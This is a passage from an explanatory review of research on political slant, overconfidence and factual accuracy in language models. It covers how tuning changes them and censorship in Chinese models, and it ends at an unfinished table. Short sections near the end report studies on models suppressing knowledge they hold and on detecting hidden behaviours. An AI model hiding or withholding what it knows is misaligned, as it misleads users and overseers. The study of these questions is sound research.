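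All 20 models did worse on the 1,056 contested findings than on the rest. The closed models averaged 60.8% on contested findings and 74.5% on the others, while the open models averaged 51.7% and 63.8%.

Politics may not explain the lower accuracy on contested findings, which may just involve harder questions. When the two camps expect different results, there is usually a respectable argument for the wrong answer. Both camps expect an oil price shock to raise inflation, for example, and a student with no political views would probably find that question easier than one about the minimum wage. Lee and colleagues matched the two camps' findings with each other, but did not match contested findings with uncontested ones of equal difficulty.

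The models did especially badly on the 178 contested findings where neither camp was right, presumably in most cases because the study found no clear effect. The published averages imply that the closed models got about a fifth of these right and the open models about a tenth, compared with 69% and 60% when one camp's expectation was correct. Individual models ranged from about 5% for GPT-4o mini to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' usual mistake was therefore probably reporting a definite effect where the study had found none, which is the opposite of false balance.

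Of the remaining 878 contested findings, 507 matched what the pro-intervention camp expected and 371 matched what the pro-market camp expected. On average, the 20 models were 10.5 percentage points more accurate when the result fitted the pro-intervention view, and 17 of them had a gap in that direction. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are among the newest models in the test.

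Lee and colleagues also calculated an error-direction score. They took the number of wrong answers that matched the pro-intervention expectation, subtracted the number that matched the pro-market one, and divided the result by the total number of errors. A score of +10 means that for every 100 errors, ten more leaned towards intervention than towards markets.

| Model | Accuracy, result fits intervention | Accuracy, result fits markets | Gap (points) | Error-direction score |
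|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models, average | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 | +2.3 |
| Open models, average | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9 |
| Grok 3 mini | 81.1% | 64.4% | +16.6 | +14.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2 |

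The gap varied by subject. It was 20.2 points in healthcare and 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, but 1.0 in trade, which had just 38 findings. Labour economics, which includes the minimum wage, fell in between.

The gap also persisted in several checks. Across five rewordings of the prompt, tested on 16 of the models, it ranged from 7.4 to 9.6 points for closed models and from 13.1 to 14.6 for open ones. To check whether the pro-market findings were harder, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of every finding from 1 to 5. They then matched findings from the two camps by subject and rating, which left 352 on each side. The average gap shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.5. However, GPT-5 mini was one of the 20 models tested, so its ratings may not reflect difficulties it shared with the others.

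### How much of the gap could be honest guessing?

A model with no preference for either camp could still produce an accuracy gap, because 57.7% of the 878 results fitted the pro-intervention view. Suppose that every question has just two possible answers, one for each camp, and that a model knows the answer to 60% of them. It guesses on the other 40%, choosing the pro-intervention answer 57.7% of the time because it has learned how often that answer is right. Its accuracy is

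- 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.577 = 83.1% when the result fits the pro-intervention view
- 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.423 = 76.9% when the result fits the pro-market view

This is a gap of 6.2 points without any bias. The gap widens when a model guesses more often. If it guesses 70% of the answers, its accuracy is 70.4% on one side and 59.6% on the other. The actual averages for the 20 models were 70.3% and 59.8%.

The match is close because the average model made almost the same number of mistakes on each side, about 151 on the 507 pro-intervention findings and 149 on the 371 pro-market ones. This means the accuracy gap can't establish a bias by itself, but it doesn't prove that the models guess this way, since the real task had four possible answers and models usually have some evidence about each question. When models picked one of the two camps' answers, they picked the pro-intervention one 59.5% of the time, only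 1.8 points more often than it was correct.

The difficulty matching doesn't rule out this explanation. A model that has learned the 57.7% rate from the economics literature would keep guessing at that rate on a set with equal numbers of findings from each side, and its accuracy gap would still be 6.2 points. The statistical model that Lee and colleagues used as a further check doesn't rule it out either. It adjusted for which model was tested, the subject, the difficulty and the direction of the effect, but not for how often each side is right. After these adjustments, the odds of a correct answer were still about 50% higher for pro-intervention findings.

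The error-direction score is a better test. On the full set of 878 findings, the guesser that knows 60% of the answers makes about 86 mistakes in each direction, so its score is zero. The closed models average +2.3, which means about six more pro-intervention errors than pro-market ones, out of about 273. This is weak evidence of a slant, because chance typically moves one model's score by about five points, and averaging doesn't remove all of that noise when the models answer the same questions. The open models' average of +7.3, or about 26 more pro-intervention errors than pro-market ones out of 350, is harder to attribute to chance.

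A model can have a high score without overestimating how often intervention works. Paul Christiano objected to the GPT-4 calibration plots on the grounds that a tuned model may always give the answer it considers more likely. If the model in the example did this, it would choose the pro-intervention answer every time it was unsure. It would be right on all the pro-intervention findings and 60% of the pro-market ones, so all its errors would favour intervention. The 57.7% probability it assigned to the pro-intervention answer would still be accurate. Researchers would need to know the model's confidence to distinguish a slanted estimate from a habit of choosing the likelier answer.

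Lee and colleagues measured confidence only for GPT-4o, using the probability it assigned to its answer, in an experiment that put one solved example before each question. GPT-4o was overconfident whichever camp was right. Its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.19 or 0.27 when the result fitted the pro-intervention view, and by 0.19 or 0.12 when the result fitted the pro-market view, depending on which camp's view the example supported. A model with a pro-intervention slant should have been more overconfident on the pro-market findings, and GPT-4o was not, but each of these figures rests on fewer than 160 questions.

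The same experiment raises a doubt about the accuracy gap itself. In every condition with an example, average accuracy on the two sides differed by no more than three points, and was sometimes higher on the pro-market findings, although Lee and colleagues conclude that a single example does not remove the asymmetry. These questions were a different selection from the 878, so the example may have closed the gap, or the gap may have been small on these questions to begin with.

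The answer key could also be slanted. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that researchers choose which effects to study and journals choose which results to publish, so the 57.7% may not reflect how often the pro-intervention view is right. Language models also supplied the two camps' expectations. If they exaggerated the pro-market view, the pro-market group would consist of findings where an exaggerated prediction came true, and these would be harder for any model to guess.

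The results are weak evidence about the effects of preference training, because nearly all of them come from tuned models. Lee and colleagues did test the base versions of two Qwen models, and both already had an accuracy gap of about ten points.

### Certainty about climate science

Economists rarely publish an agreed level of confidence in their findings, but climate scientists do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, attaches labels such as "medium confidence" to many of its statements. It bases the labels on the amount and quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. A model can therefore be wrong about a true climate claim by overstating the claim's certainty.

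*CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) collected 8,094 statements and their confidence labels from the IPCC's latest assessment. It tested three models on 300 of the statements with the labels removed, asking them to choose between low, medium, high and very high confidence. GPT-4, the best of the three, chose the right label 44% of the time, or 47% after seeing four examples. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and three people without climate expertise averaged 36%.

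To measure overconfidence, Lacombe and colleagues scored the confidence labels from 0 (low) to 3 (very high). On average, Cohere's Command XL overstated the experts' confidence by about 0.7 of a level, while GPT-4 overstated it by 0.04 without examples and 0.08 with them.

All three models overstated the certainty of statements that the IPCC had labelled low or medium confidence. This could be overconfidence, or the models may have been unable to tell the statements apart. A model that scored every statement 1.5, the middle of the scale, would overstate the low and medium ones and understate the high and very high ones by the same amounts. GPT-4 without examples was close to this, since its average score rose by only 0.22 for each step up in the experts' confidence. If the models couldn't tell the statements apart, users would still be misled about the weakest claims, but not because the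 models generally tend to sound certain.

A follow-up tested newer models, including some that reason at length before they answer. In Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, the best model working from memory was Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 48.7%. The study also varied how many tokens of reasoning Gemini 2.5 Flash could use:

| Reasoning allowed | Accuracy on IPCC labels |
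|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| 64–192 tokens (best result) | 45.0% |
| 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens (the maximum) | 41.7% |

Longer reasoning also made the model overstate certainty more. Its average score was 6% above the experts' with no reasoning and 21.3% above with 384 tokens of reasoning. This may be because a model looking for reasons to believe a statement will usually find some. When Lacombe and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web, its accuracy rose to 89.3%. They take this as a sign that models lack evidence more than reasoning ability. However, the IPCC prints its confidence label at the end of each statement, so a search could return the label itself.

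Neither study sorted the statements by political side, so neither can show whether the errors favour one. Overstating the certainty of a climate impact would help the case for stronger climate policy, while overstating the certainty of an obstacle to cutting emissions might help the case against it. Since much of the IPCC's work concerns warming and its effects, a model that overstated the certainty of every statement would probably help the case for stronger policy more often, even if it had no political bias.

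A test on cancer hazards suggests that the overstatement on climate reflects general overconfidence more than extra error on a charged topic. The International Agency for Research on Cancer groups chemicals and other exposures by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Gemini 2.5 Flash overstated the agency's confidence by 15.6% without reasoning and by 35.6% with 320 tokens of reasoning. Few of these exposures divide political parties, yet the overstatement was larger than for climate.

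### Quizzes based on official figures

Official statistics could also supply the answers to questions about crime and immigration. There seems to be no test on either subject as large as the economics one, but smaller tests have covered mixed political topics. Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026) describes a quiz by the American research group Just Facts, which asked four chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions. Just Facts wrote each question to draw out a falsehood that it associated with the left or the right.

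The group appears to be conservative. Its president wrote the article for Issues & Insights, an opinion site that was founded by journalists from the editorial page of *Investor's Business Daily* and tells its readers it risks "being targeted by the left". This is a reason to look closely at the questions, although the results could still be correct.

The article gives percentages but not the number of questions on each side. The error counts in the table are based on a split of 67 questions aimed at left-wing falsehoods and 33 aimed at right-wing ones, which fits the percentages and the reported total of 74 wrong answers.

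| Chatbot | Correct, right-wing falsehoods | Correct, left-wing falsehoods | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% | 2 of 33 and 17 of 67 |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% | 3 of 33 and 16 of 67 |
| Claude | 91% | 81% | 3 of 33 and 13 of 67 |
| Grok | 73% | 84% | 9 of 33 and 11 of 67 |

Three of the four chatbots did worse on the questions aimed at left-wing falsehoods than on those aimed at right-wing ones, but only ChatGPT's difference was statistically significant. One more mistake on the right-wing questions would lower a chatbot's score on them by three percentage points.

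Some of the answers in the key are sound. One question asked whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other nation, as President Trump had claimed. The answer was no, because the country ranked fifth among 36 developed countries. Other answers depend on the question's exact wording. Just Facts said government funding per college student had risen by 31% since 2000, after inflation, and treated the opposite claim as a left-wing falsehood. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders had said that funding fell, but they counted only state and local money. The question did say "government funding", so the key is defensible, but a chatbot that answered "decreased" might have been relying on an accurate figure for a narrower category of funding.

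A question about the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines required more judgement. Claude was asked whether the total death rate in the main clinical trials was higher in the vaccine group or the placebo group. Deaths were 13% more frequent in the vaccine group, but only about 0.1% of each group died and the difference was not statistically significant, so the correct answer in the key was "about the same". Claude answered "vaccine", which is true of the raw numbers, and Just Facts classed this as a right-wing falsehood. Claude later added that real-world evidence had since reversed the finding, and Just Facts classed that as a left-wing falsehood on the grounds that randomised trials are better evidence. But trials with so few deaths could not have detected a modest difference in either direction, and researchers can reasonably disagree about how much weight to give larger, less controlled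 studies.

The choice of questions is a bigger problem than any single answer. If the 67 questions aimed at the left were harder than the 33 aimed at the right, even an unbiased chatbot would do worse on them. Just Facts wrote down its analysis plan before the test, which prevented it from changing the scoring afterwards but could not make the two sets equally difficult. Many of the questions had also appeared online in an earlier Just Facts project, and both Grok and Claude cited the group's website in some answers.

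For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact looked for a wider range of faults. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Some questions were about contested subjects, such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main piece of misinformation associated with the more sensitive questions.

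The most common errors did not obviously favour either side. Chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, or described a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Such errors can still have political effects. If a government has recently cut a payment to asylum seekers, a chatbot that gives the old amount makes the system look more generous than it is, and the reverse is true if the payment has gone up. An evaluator who tested only one of these cases could mistake an out-of-date model for a biased one.

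Full Fact also found that some answers changed from one day to the next. If a chatbot gives two different firm answers and the facts have not changed, at least one of those answers was too confident.

### When one party's claims are rated false more often

Users of the social network X can ask a chatbot to check a post by tagging the chatbot in a reply. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers about 1.67 million such requests to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search service, from February to September 2025. Both chatbots were more likely to rate a post as inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account.

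This difference doesn't show that the chatbots are biased against Republicans. Suppose that users submit 1,000 posts from each of two parties, and that 400 of Party A's posts are false but only 250 of Party B's. A checker that catches 80% of false posts and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, whichever party they come from, will reject 380 of Party A's posts (320 false and 60 true) and 275 of Party B's (200 false and 75 true), because more of Party A's posts are false.

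Equal rejection rates wouldn't show that the checker is fair either. If it wrongly rejected 24% of Party B's true posts, it would reject 380 posts from each party, but a much larger share of Party B's true posts than of the other party's. A proper test needs an independent verdict on every post, so that evaluators can compare how often the checker rejects each party's true claims and accepts each party's false ones.

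*@Grok Is This True?* notes that professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters have also judged Republican posts on X inaccurate more often. A real difference in accuracy is therefore a plausible explanation, although fact-checkers could share a bias with the chatbots. The posts were also not a random sample of what either party's supporters write. Users of both parties were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, and they may have picked the most doubtful ones.

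Researchers compared the chatbots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings agreed with the humans' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The chatbots were therefore somewhat less reliable than people, who often disagreed among themselves. A sample of 100 is too small to give useful separate error rates for each party's true and false claims. Grok and Perplexity agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one called a claim true and the other called it false, so at least one of them must have been wrong.

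### Keeping the fact and changing the words

Another approach tests models on two wordings of the same claim, which avoids having to compare different claims. *PolBiX* (Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues, 2025) took German claims from news articles, social media and fact-checks, and replaced one word in each with a more politically loaded term for the same thing. For example, "social contributions" became "mandatory contributions", which suggests a right-wing view. If a model labels one version true and the other false, the wording has changed its answer, and researchers can detect this without knowing whether the claim is true.

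Two annotators checked that changing a word left the factual meaning intact, which reduced 3,677 candidate claims to 930 pairs. Five annotators then judged whether each new word moved the claim to the left or the right, and whether it was judgemental, such as "dirt slingers" for coal power stations. Six models rated both versions of every claim as true or false. Jakob and colleagues estimated how the political shift and the judgemental word each affected the rating of the new version, after adjusting for the same model's rating of the original.

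Judgemental words made the models more likely to call a claim false in 32 of 33 analyses, which covered different models, prompts and subjects. The political direction of the new word had a significant effect in only six, with four favouring left-leaning wording and two favouring right-leaning wording. OpenAI's o4-mini favoured left-leaning wording on social issues with one prompt and right-leaning wording on economic issues with another. Llama 3.3 70B favoured left-leaning wording overall with the basic prompt, but right-leaning wording on economic issues when the prompt also asked it to be objective.

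The political effects were not always small. For Llama 3.3 with the basic prompt, the estimate implies that replacing a left-leaning word with a right-leaning one would lower a 50% chance of a "true" verdict to about 39%. But the models also differed greatly in how often they accepted claims as true. Of the original claims, about 62% were labelled true, but GPT-4o mini accepted 76% and o4-mini only 27%.

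These results suggest that some apparent political bias is a reaction to tone. If one side's posts contain more insults, a model that is more likely to reject insultingly worded claims will reject more of that side's claims, including true ones. This would still harm that side, but the remedy would differ from the remedy for bias against its views. The reaction may also be partly justified, because calling a government a "puppet government" arguably adds a claim, and a model might reasonably reject the sentence because of it.

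Jakob and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the models are free of political bias. The annotators agreed poorly about which way a word leaned (0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which would make a real political effect harder to detect. All five annotators were on the libertarian side of a political test, and most were on the economic left. The method also tests only wording, so a model that was wrong about the effects of every right-wing policy would pass if it gave the same wrong answer to both versions of each claim.

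A question's wording can also presuppose a false claim. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, asked a Llama model whether German voters resented the far-right AfD's opposition to permanent border controls within the European Union. The AfD supports such controls, but the model replied that many voters were angry about its opposition.

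## Do models change on political material when they are tuned?

Most of the models that gave poor answers to questions about economics, climate or current affairs had already been tuned, so their errors could have come from any stage of training. If a chatbot underestimates the job losses from a minimum wage, the cause may be the news articles it learned from, the example conversations used for SFT, or the raters' preferences. Comparing two companies' chatbots can't identify the cause, because they differ in training text, size and tuning.

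Comparing a base model with its tuned version holds the pretraining text constant but combines the effects of everything the developer did in between. Suppose a model's confidence favours the left's claims by 0.05 before tuning, by 0.12 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and by 0.13 after preference training. Someone with only the first and last versions might attribute the whole 0.08 increase to raters, although preference training added only 0.01. Separating the stages requires checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), which few developers publish.

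### Checking the same claims at different stages

*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) made this kind of comparison using claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already rated. Each prompt gave a model four worked examples, then presented a claim as a social media post and asked whether it was true or false. The model's score was the probability of "False" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

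The prompts could also include a profile of an invented poster, with a randomly chosen age, job, education and other details. AlDahoul and Zaki tested whether models doubt a claim more when it comes from someone in a lower-status job, such as a line cook, than when it comes from an accountant or an executive. They were studying bias about occupation rather than politics, but their results also show how well models separated true from false claims, on mostly political material, before and after tuning.

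The main test used 1,792 claims and the base and final versions of six models. Two of the six share a base model, Llama 3.1 70B. Meta tuned one, and the Allen Institute for AI tuned the other with its Tülu 3 method. The institute tuned its own OLMo 2 with a version of the same method.

In the table, discernment is the average score on false claims minus the average score on true ones. The job gap is the extra doubt about lower-status posters. Both are in probit units, where 0 corresponds to a probability of 50% and, near 50%, a difference of 0.01 equals about 0.4 percentage points.

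| Model | Tuning method | Discernment, base to final | Change in job gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta's | 0.85 to 1.27 | −0.002 |
| Tülu 3 70B | Tülu 3 | 0.85 to 1.40 | +0.021 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Based on Tülu 3 | 0.79 to 1.46 | +0.023 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 3 27B | Their makers' | 0.70–0.83 to 1.11–2.34 | +0.003 to +0.012 |

Discernment rose in all six models. If the Tülu model's scores for true and false claims were equally far from 50%, its probability of "False" would have risen from about 66% to 76% on false claims and fallen from about 34% to 24% on true ones.

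The rise in discernment may well reflect better fact-checking, but discernment would also rise if the model's scores only became more extreme. Multiplying every score by 1.65 turns 0.85 into 1.40 without moving any claim across the 50% line or changing the order in which the scores rank the claims. Tuning tends to make models overconfident on trivia, so more extreme scores could account for some of the rise. ECE or a Brier score would show whether the new probabilities fit the facts better. AlDahoul and Zaki report neither, although their data would be enough to calculate both.

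Tuning reliably increased suspicion of lower-status posters only in the two models tuned with the Tülu 3 recipe, and by less than one percentage point. Meta's tuning of one of the two base models did not produce the increase, so the effect is specific to the recipe. Even with that recipe, OLMo 2 showed the effect when the poster's job was part of a natural-sounding bio but not when the prompt listed it on a profile card.

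The timing suggests that preference training did not start the effect. AlDahoul and Zaki tested OLMo 2 at four stages on 400 new claims. The base model treated lower-status posters as slightly more trustworthy than others, with a job gap of −0.009. The gap reversed to +0.010 after SFT and was +0.014 at the end of tuning. In Tülu 70B, the gap grew more gradually, from +0.012 after SFT to +0.016 after DPO and +0.021 at the end. AlDahoul and Zaki also searched the 866,138 conversations in the SFT data but found no single source that paired lower-status jobs with doubtful replies.

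They then looked at OLMo 2's internal activity. A simple classifier could identify the poster's job from it almost perfectly at every stage, so the model already encoded jobs before tuning. Next, they calculated the average difference in activity between lower-status and higher-status versions of the same profile, and added increasing amounts of that difference while the model was answering. This pushed the base model towards "True" and the tuned model towards "False". Similarly, a base model may already encode which political camp a claim belongs to, and tuning could change how that affects its verdict.

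Judged by its verdicts, OLMo 2 became fairer with tuning. At every stage, about 2% of matched pairs of posters received different verdicts on the same claim. In the base model these differences favoured lower-status posters by 0.9 percentage points, while in the tuned model they almost cancelled out. A researcher who measured probabilities instead would report that tuning had reversed a bias rather than removed one.

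### The poster's party

A smaller part of the study did use a political cue. It paired 552 politically neutral claims with a profile that said "Proud Democrat", "Proud Republican" or nothing about party. Only the label changed, so differences in the claims' accuracy could not affect the comparison, whereas chatbots on X may rate Republicans' posts as inaccurate more often because those posts are less accurate.

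Tuning made both Llama-based models more doubtful of Republican-labelled posts relative to Democrat-labelled ones, by 0.021 with Meta's method and 0.064 with Tülu 3, or roughly 1 and 2.5 percentage points. OLMo 2 moved by 0.024 in the opposite direction. AlDahoul and Zaki, who treat the party results as secondary, infer that the direction depends on the base model, because the models with the same base moved the same way while those with the same recipe did not. Three models are too few to establish this. Because the claims were neutral, the results concern trust in a speaker and can't show whether tuning makes a model more willing to believe one party's version of contested facts.

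### How a comparison can go wrong

Earlier rounds of the project produced three apparent findings that further testing overturned. The same mistakes could easily affect research on political bias.

One misleading result came from trying to adjust for tuned models being more extreme. The figures for a 7-billion-parameter model imply a job gap of about −0.04 before tuning and −0.03 after it, a change of +0.01. Its discernment had grown about 2.5 times, and multiplying the starting gap by the same factor made that gap −0.10 and the change +0.07. Almost all of this large effect came from the multiplication. AlDahoul and Zaki now recommend the raw change as the main result, with the adjusted one as a check. The raw change can mislead too, since the same sharpening would widen a base model's political gap from 0.04 to 0.10 even if tuning added no new preference.

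Training also shifts a model's reactions to irrelevant details. The effect of a favourite-colour emoji in the poster's profile moved by up to 0.029, more than the effect of the poster's job. AlDahoul and Zaki therefore counted a change in the job gap only if it exceeded the usual drift for colours, star signs, seasons and pets. Studies of political opinion rarely have a control like this, so some of the small shifts they report may be drift.

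The remaining problem is that a model may be unable to do the task at one of the stages. Of the 11 models AlDahoul and Zaki tried over the whole project, five failed a basic check. For example, two could barely tell true claims from false ones, and another put at most 3% of its probability on "True" and "False" after tuning. The models that failed the check still produced plausible-looking effects.

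### Opinions before and after tuning

The best-known evidence that tuning moves models to the left comes from opinion polls. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to American poll questions with those of different groups of people. Models tuned on human feedback answered more like liberal and well-educated Americans than base models did.

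Lerner and Yvon (2026) note in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* that later surveys have mostly found that tuned models lean left. But they also point out that the answers can change when "agree or disagree" becomes "disagree or agree", and that one research team found base models' answers too unstable to survey.

In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) found a way to question base models. When they asked a base model a political question directly, "yes" and "no" were usually not among its ten most likely next tokens. So they showed it a Swiss member of parliament's answers to 60 questions and had it predict that politician's answer to one more. They repeated this for up to 192 politicians and defined bias as the average predicted probability of "yes" minus the share of politicians who had said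 yes. The table gives the bias, in percentage points, on four of their seven statements for two sizes of Llama 3.1.

| Statement | 8B, base to tuned | 70B, base to tuned |
|---|---|---|
| A child does best if one parent stays at home full-time | +17.7 to −28.9 | +21.0 to −26.5 |
| Punishing criminals matters more than reintegrating them | −3.6 to −26.4 | −2.9 to −18.8 |
| The innocent have nothing to fear from state security measures | +12.3 to +31.5 | +8.2 to 0.0 |
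| Digitalisation offers far more opportunities than risks | −26.8 to −73.1 | −23.5 to +0.9 |

Haller and colleagues found no consistent shift to either side across all the questions, and most changes were small or moderate. Both models moved away from the conservative answer on parenting and crime. On state security, the smaller model moved further towards agreement and the larger one lost its bias.

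Even the largest reversal may not be a change of opinion, because a loss of calibration can look like a move to the left on this measure. About 30% of the politicians agreed with the statement on parenting, so a model that predicted "no" for every one of them with complete confidence would have a bias of about −30. Both tuned models came close to that, and their accuracy was exactly that of always predicting "no". They were therefore probably giving nearly all the probability to the more common answer, which is the pattern Paul Christiano described.

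### From partisan to balanced text

Questionnaires require a model to choose an answer, but users often ask open questions. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model often completed them in a partisan voice, though not always from the same side. It wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The tuned model described Medicare for All and began to list arguments for and against abortion access. Tam suggests that this explains why surveys find a political lean where open prompts do not, since a model that can only agree or disagree cannot present both sides.

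Tam also measured the change with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to distinguish Republican politicians' tweets from Democratic ones. The standard deviation of the probe's scores across the 84 prompts fell from 0.235 in the base model to 0.07 in the tuned one. But Tam trained the probe on the tuned model and cautions that its scores may not measure partisanship in the base model. The text samples are therefore better evidence of the change than the scores.

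The samples show a change in tone, but not whether accuracy changed, because Tam did not check the facts in either version. The base model generated text describing abortion access as a right, followed by the checkable claim that 87% of American counties have no abortion provider. The tuned model generated a neutral summary of the debate. Replacing a claim with a summary removes an error if the claim was false, but it can create false balance if the evidence supports the claim.

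The result may also be specific to how Meta tuned this model, which was with SFT, DPO and rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best for further training), but no reinforcement learning. Other methods might affect partisan text differently.

Tam argues that tuning leaves the model's partisan tendencies in place but disconnects them from what it writes. In one experiment, Tam added internal activity associated with either anti-Biden rhetoric or progressive advocacy. The base model's text took on the matching partisan slant, while the tuned model's stayed balanced. But the disconnection can't be complete, because earlier work had made the tuned model write partisan text by pushing its activity along the probe's whole partisan direction.

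Lerner and Yvon's own results also suggest that much of what a model learns about parties survives tuning. They measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts a text, for texts by political parties in 37 languages. Across five pairs of base and tuned models, perplexity was generally higher for texts by far-right and nationalist parties than for those by social democratic parties. Tuning hardly affected this difference. For speeches in the European Parliament, the correlation between base and tuned models' perplexities was 0.99. This supports their conclusion that the difference comes from pretraining. But a model can predict a party's speeches well without endorsing them, so tuning could still have shifted the answers that users see.

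### Political content of the training data

Training data may help explain where a model's political lean comes from. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify documents from each stage of OLMo 3's training as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
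|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Final part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The tuning data had a smaller share of political material than the pretraining data, but that material was much more one-sided. The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning material may be even higher, because the classifier recognised only 59% of left-leaning articles in a test on news articles, compared with 75% of right-leaning ones.

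OLMo 3's opinions nevertheless leaned the same way at every stage, from the base model onwards. Ceron and colleagues tested it on 239 statements from European voting guides, each in 72 wordings. It tended to favour a larger welfare state and environmental protection, for example, and to oppose stricter migration policy. They also compared its average position in eight policy areas with the positions in the training documents. The correlation was 0.91 or 0.92 for the base model (depending on which pretraining data they used), 0.96 after SFT and 0.93 after DPO.

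They conclude that pretraining had already established the link between data and opinions. The evidence is consistent with this, but eight policy areas are too few to tell whether tuning strengthened the link. Base models also answer less consistently than tuned ones, so the strength of their positions is harder to judge.

A one-sided dataset can still be accurate. For example, an article in favour of renewable energy can contain only correct figures. DPO trains on pairs of answers, so we can't tell which way that stage pushed the model from a count of left-leaning documents alone.

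### Subjects censored in China

The direction of pressure is known for subjects that the Chinese government censors, whereas for most contested claims it is unclear which side, if any, tuning would favour. If tuning distorts factual answers to suit an authority, it should make Chinese models less accurate about events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and were less accurate, though the differences were smaller on less sensitive questions. Because the study compares models from different developers, the cause could be either tuning or pretraining. Pretraining is a plausible cause, since *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that commercial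 models describe China's institutions and leaders more positively when prompted in Chinese than in English, and attributes such effects to state-controlled media in the training data.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven base models with their tuned versions. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names to cancel out any preference for a role or name order. After tuning, all three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable.

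Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. Its log-odds of choosing China rose from −0.15 to +2.91 (a probability of about 46% to 95%), and it was the only one of the seven models that ended up clearly on China's side. Six of the seven shifted towards their maker's side, which is suggestive, but if the directions were random, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight.

The preference also depended on how Qwen had to answer. When Bladon and Bent let it write a sentence or two of reasoning first, it chose China and the other country almost equally often. The disputes in the scenarios have no factually correct answer, and they leave out Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xinjiang, where a model could get the facts wrong. The study also can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training, because the developers did not disclose enough about their methods.

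Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained another model to reproduce Qwen 2.5's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two models still differed (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*). Some of the largest differences were on subjects sensitive in China. This suggests that Qwen processes those subjects unusually, but these differences can't show whether tuning is the cause or whether Qwen's answers are accurate.

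*Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (Sanchez, 2026) tested facts, but on a base model, the base version of Qwen3 8B. For each of 31 facts about subjects such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang, Sanchez compared the probability of a true statement with those of false alternatives. The model gave the true statement the highest probability for 14 facts, including eight of the nine neutral ones but only one of the five most provocative.

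Sanchez interprets this as knowledge that the model has but suppresses when the framing becomes more hostile. However, the neutral and provocative items state different facts. One Tiananmen item says that the government sent troops against protesters, and another says that it now censors discussion of the killings, so the model may know one fact better. The scoring also sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens, which puts longer statements at a disadvantage. The result is a reason to doubt that base models are accurate on these subjects, but it can't show what tuning does to them because Sanchez gives no matching score for the tuned version.

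*R1dacted* (2025) comes closer to comparing accuracy, though both of its models had already been tuned. It compares DeepSeek's R1 with R1-1776, a version that the search company Perplexity trained further to remove R1's censorship. OpenAI's o3 judged which model's answers to censorship-prone prompts were more factual, and it chose the original model's in 62.5% of cases. The further training may therefore have introduced new errors, unless o3's judgments were wrong.

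A full comparison would also need to count refusals separately from errors. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) scores false answers 0, refusals 50 and accurate answers 100. A model that always refuses would average 50, and so would one that gives accurate answers half the time and false answers the other half. If tuning made the second model refuse every question, its average would stay the same.

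### Measured and missing comparisons

The table summarises what researchers have measured on political material in the same models before and after tuning.

| Measure | Findings | What is missing |
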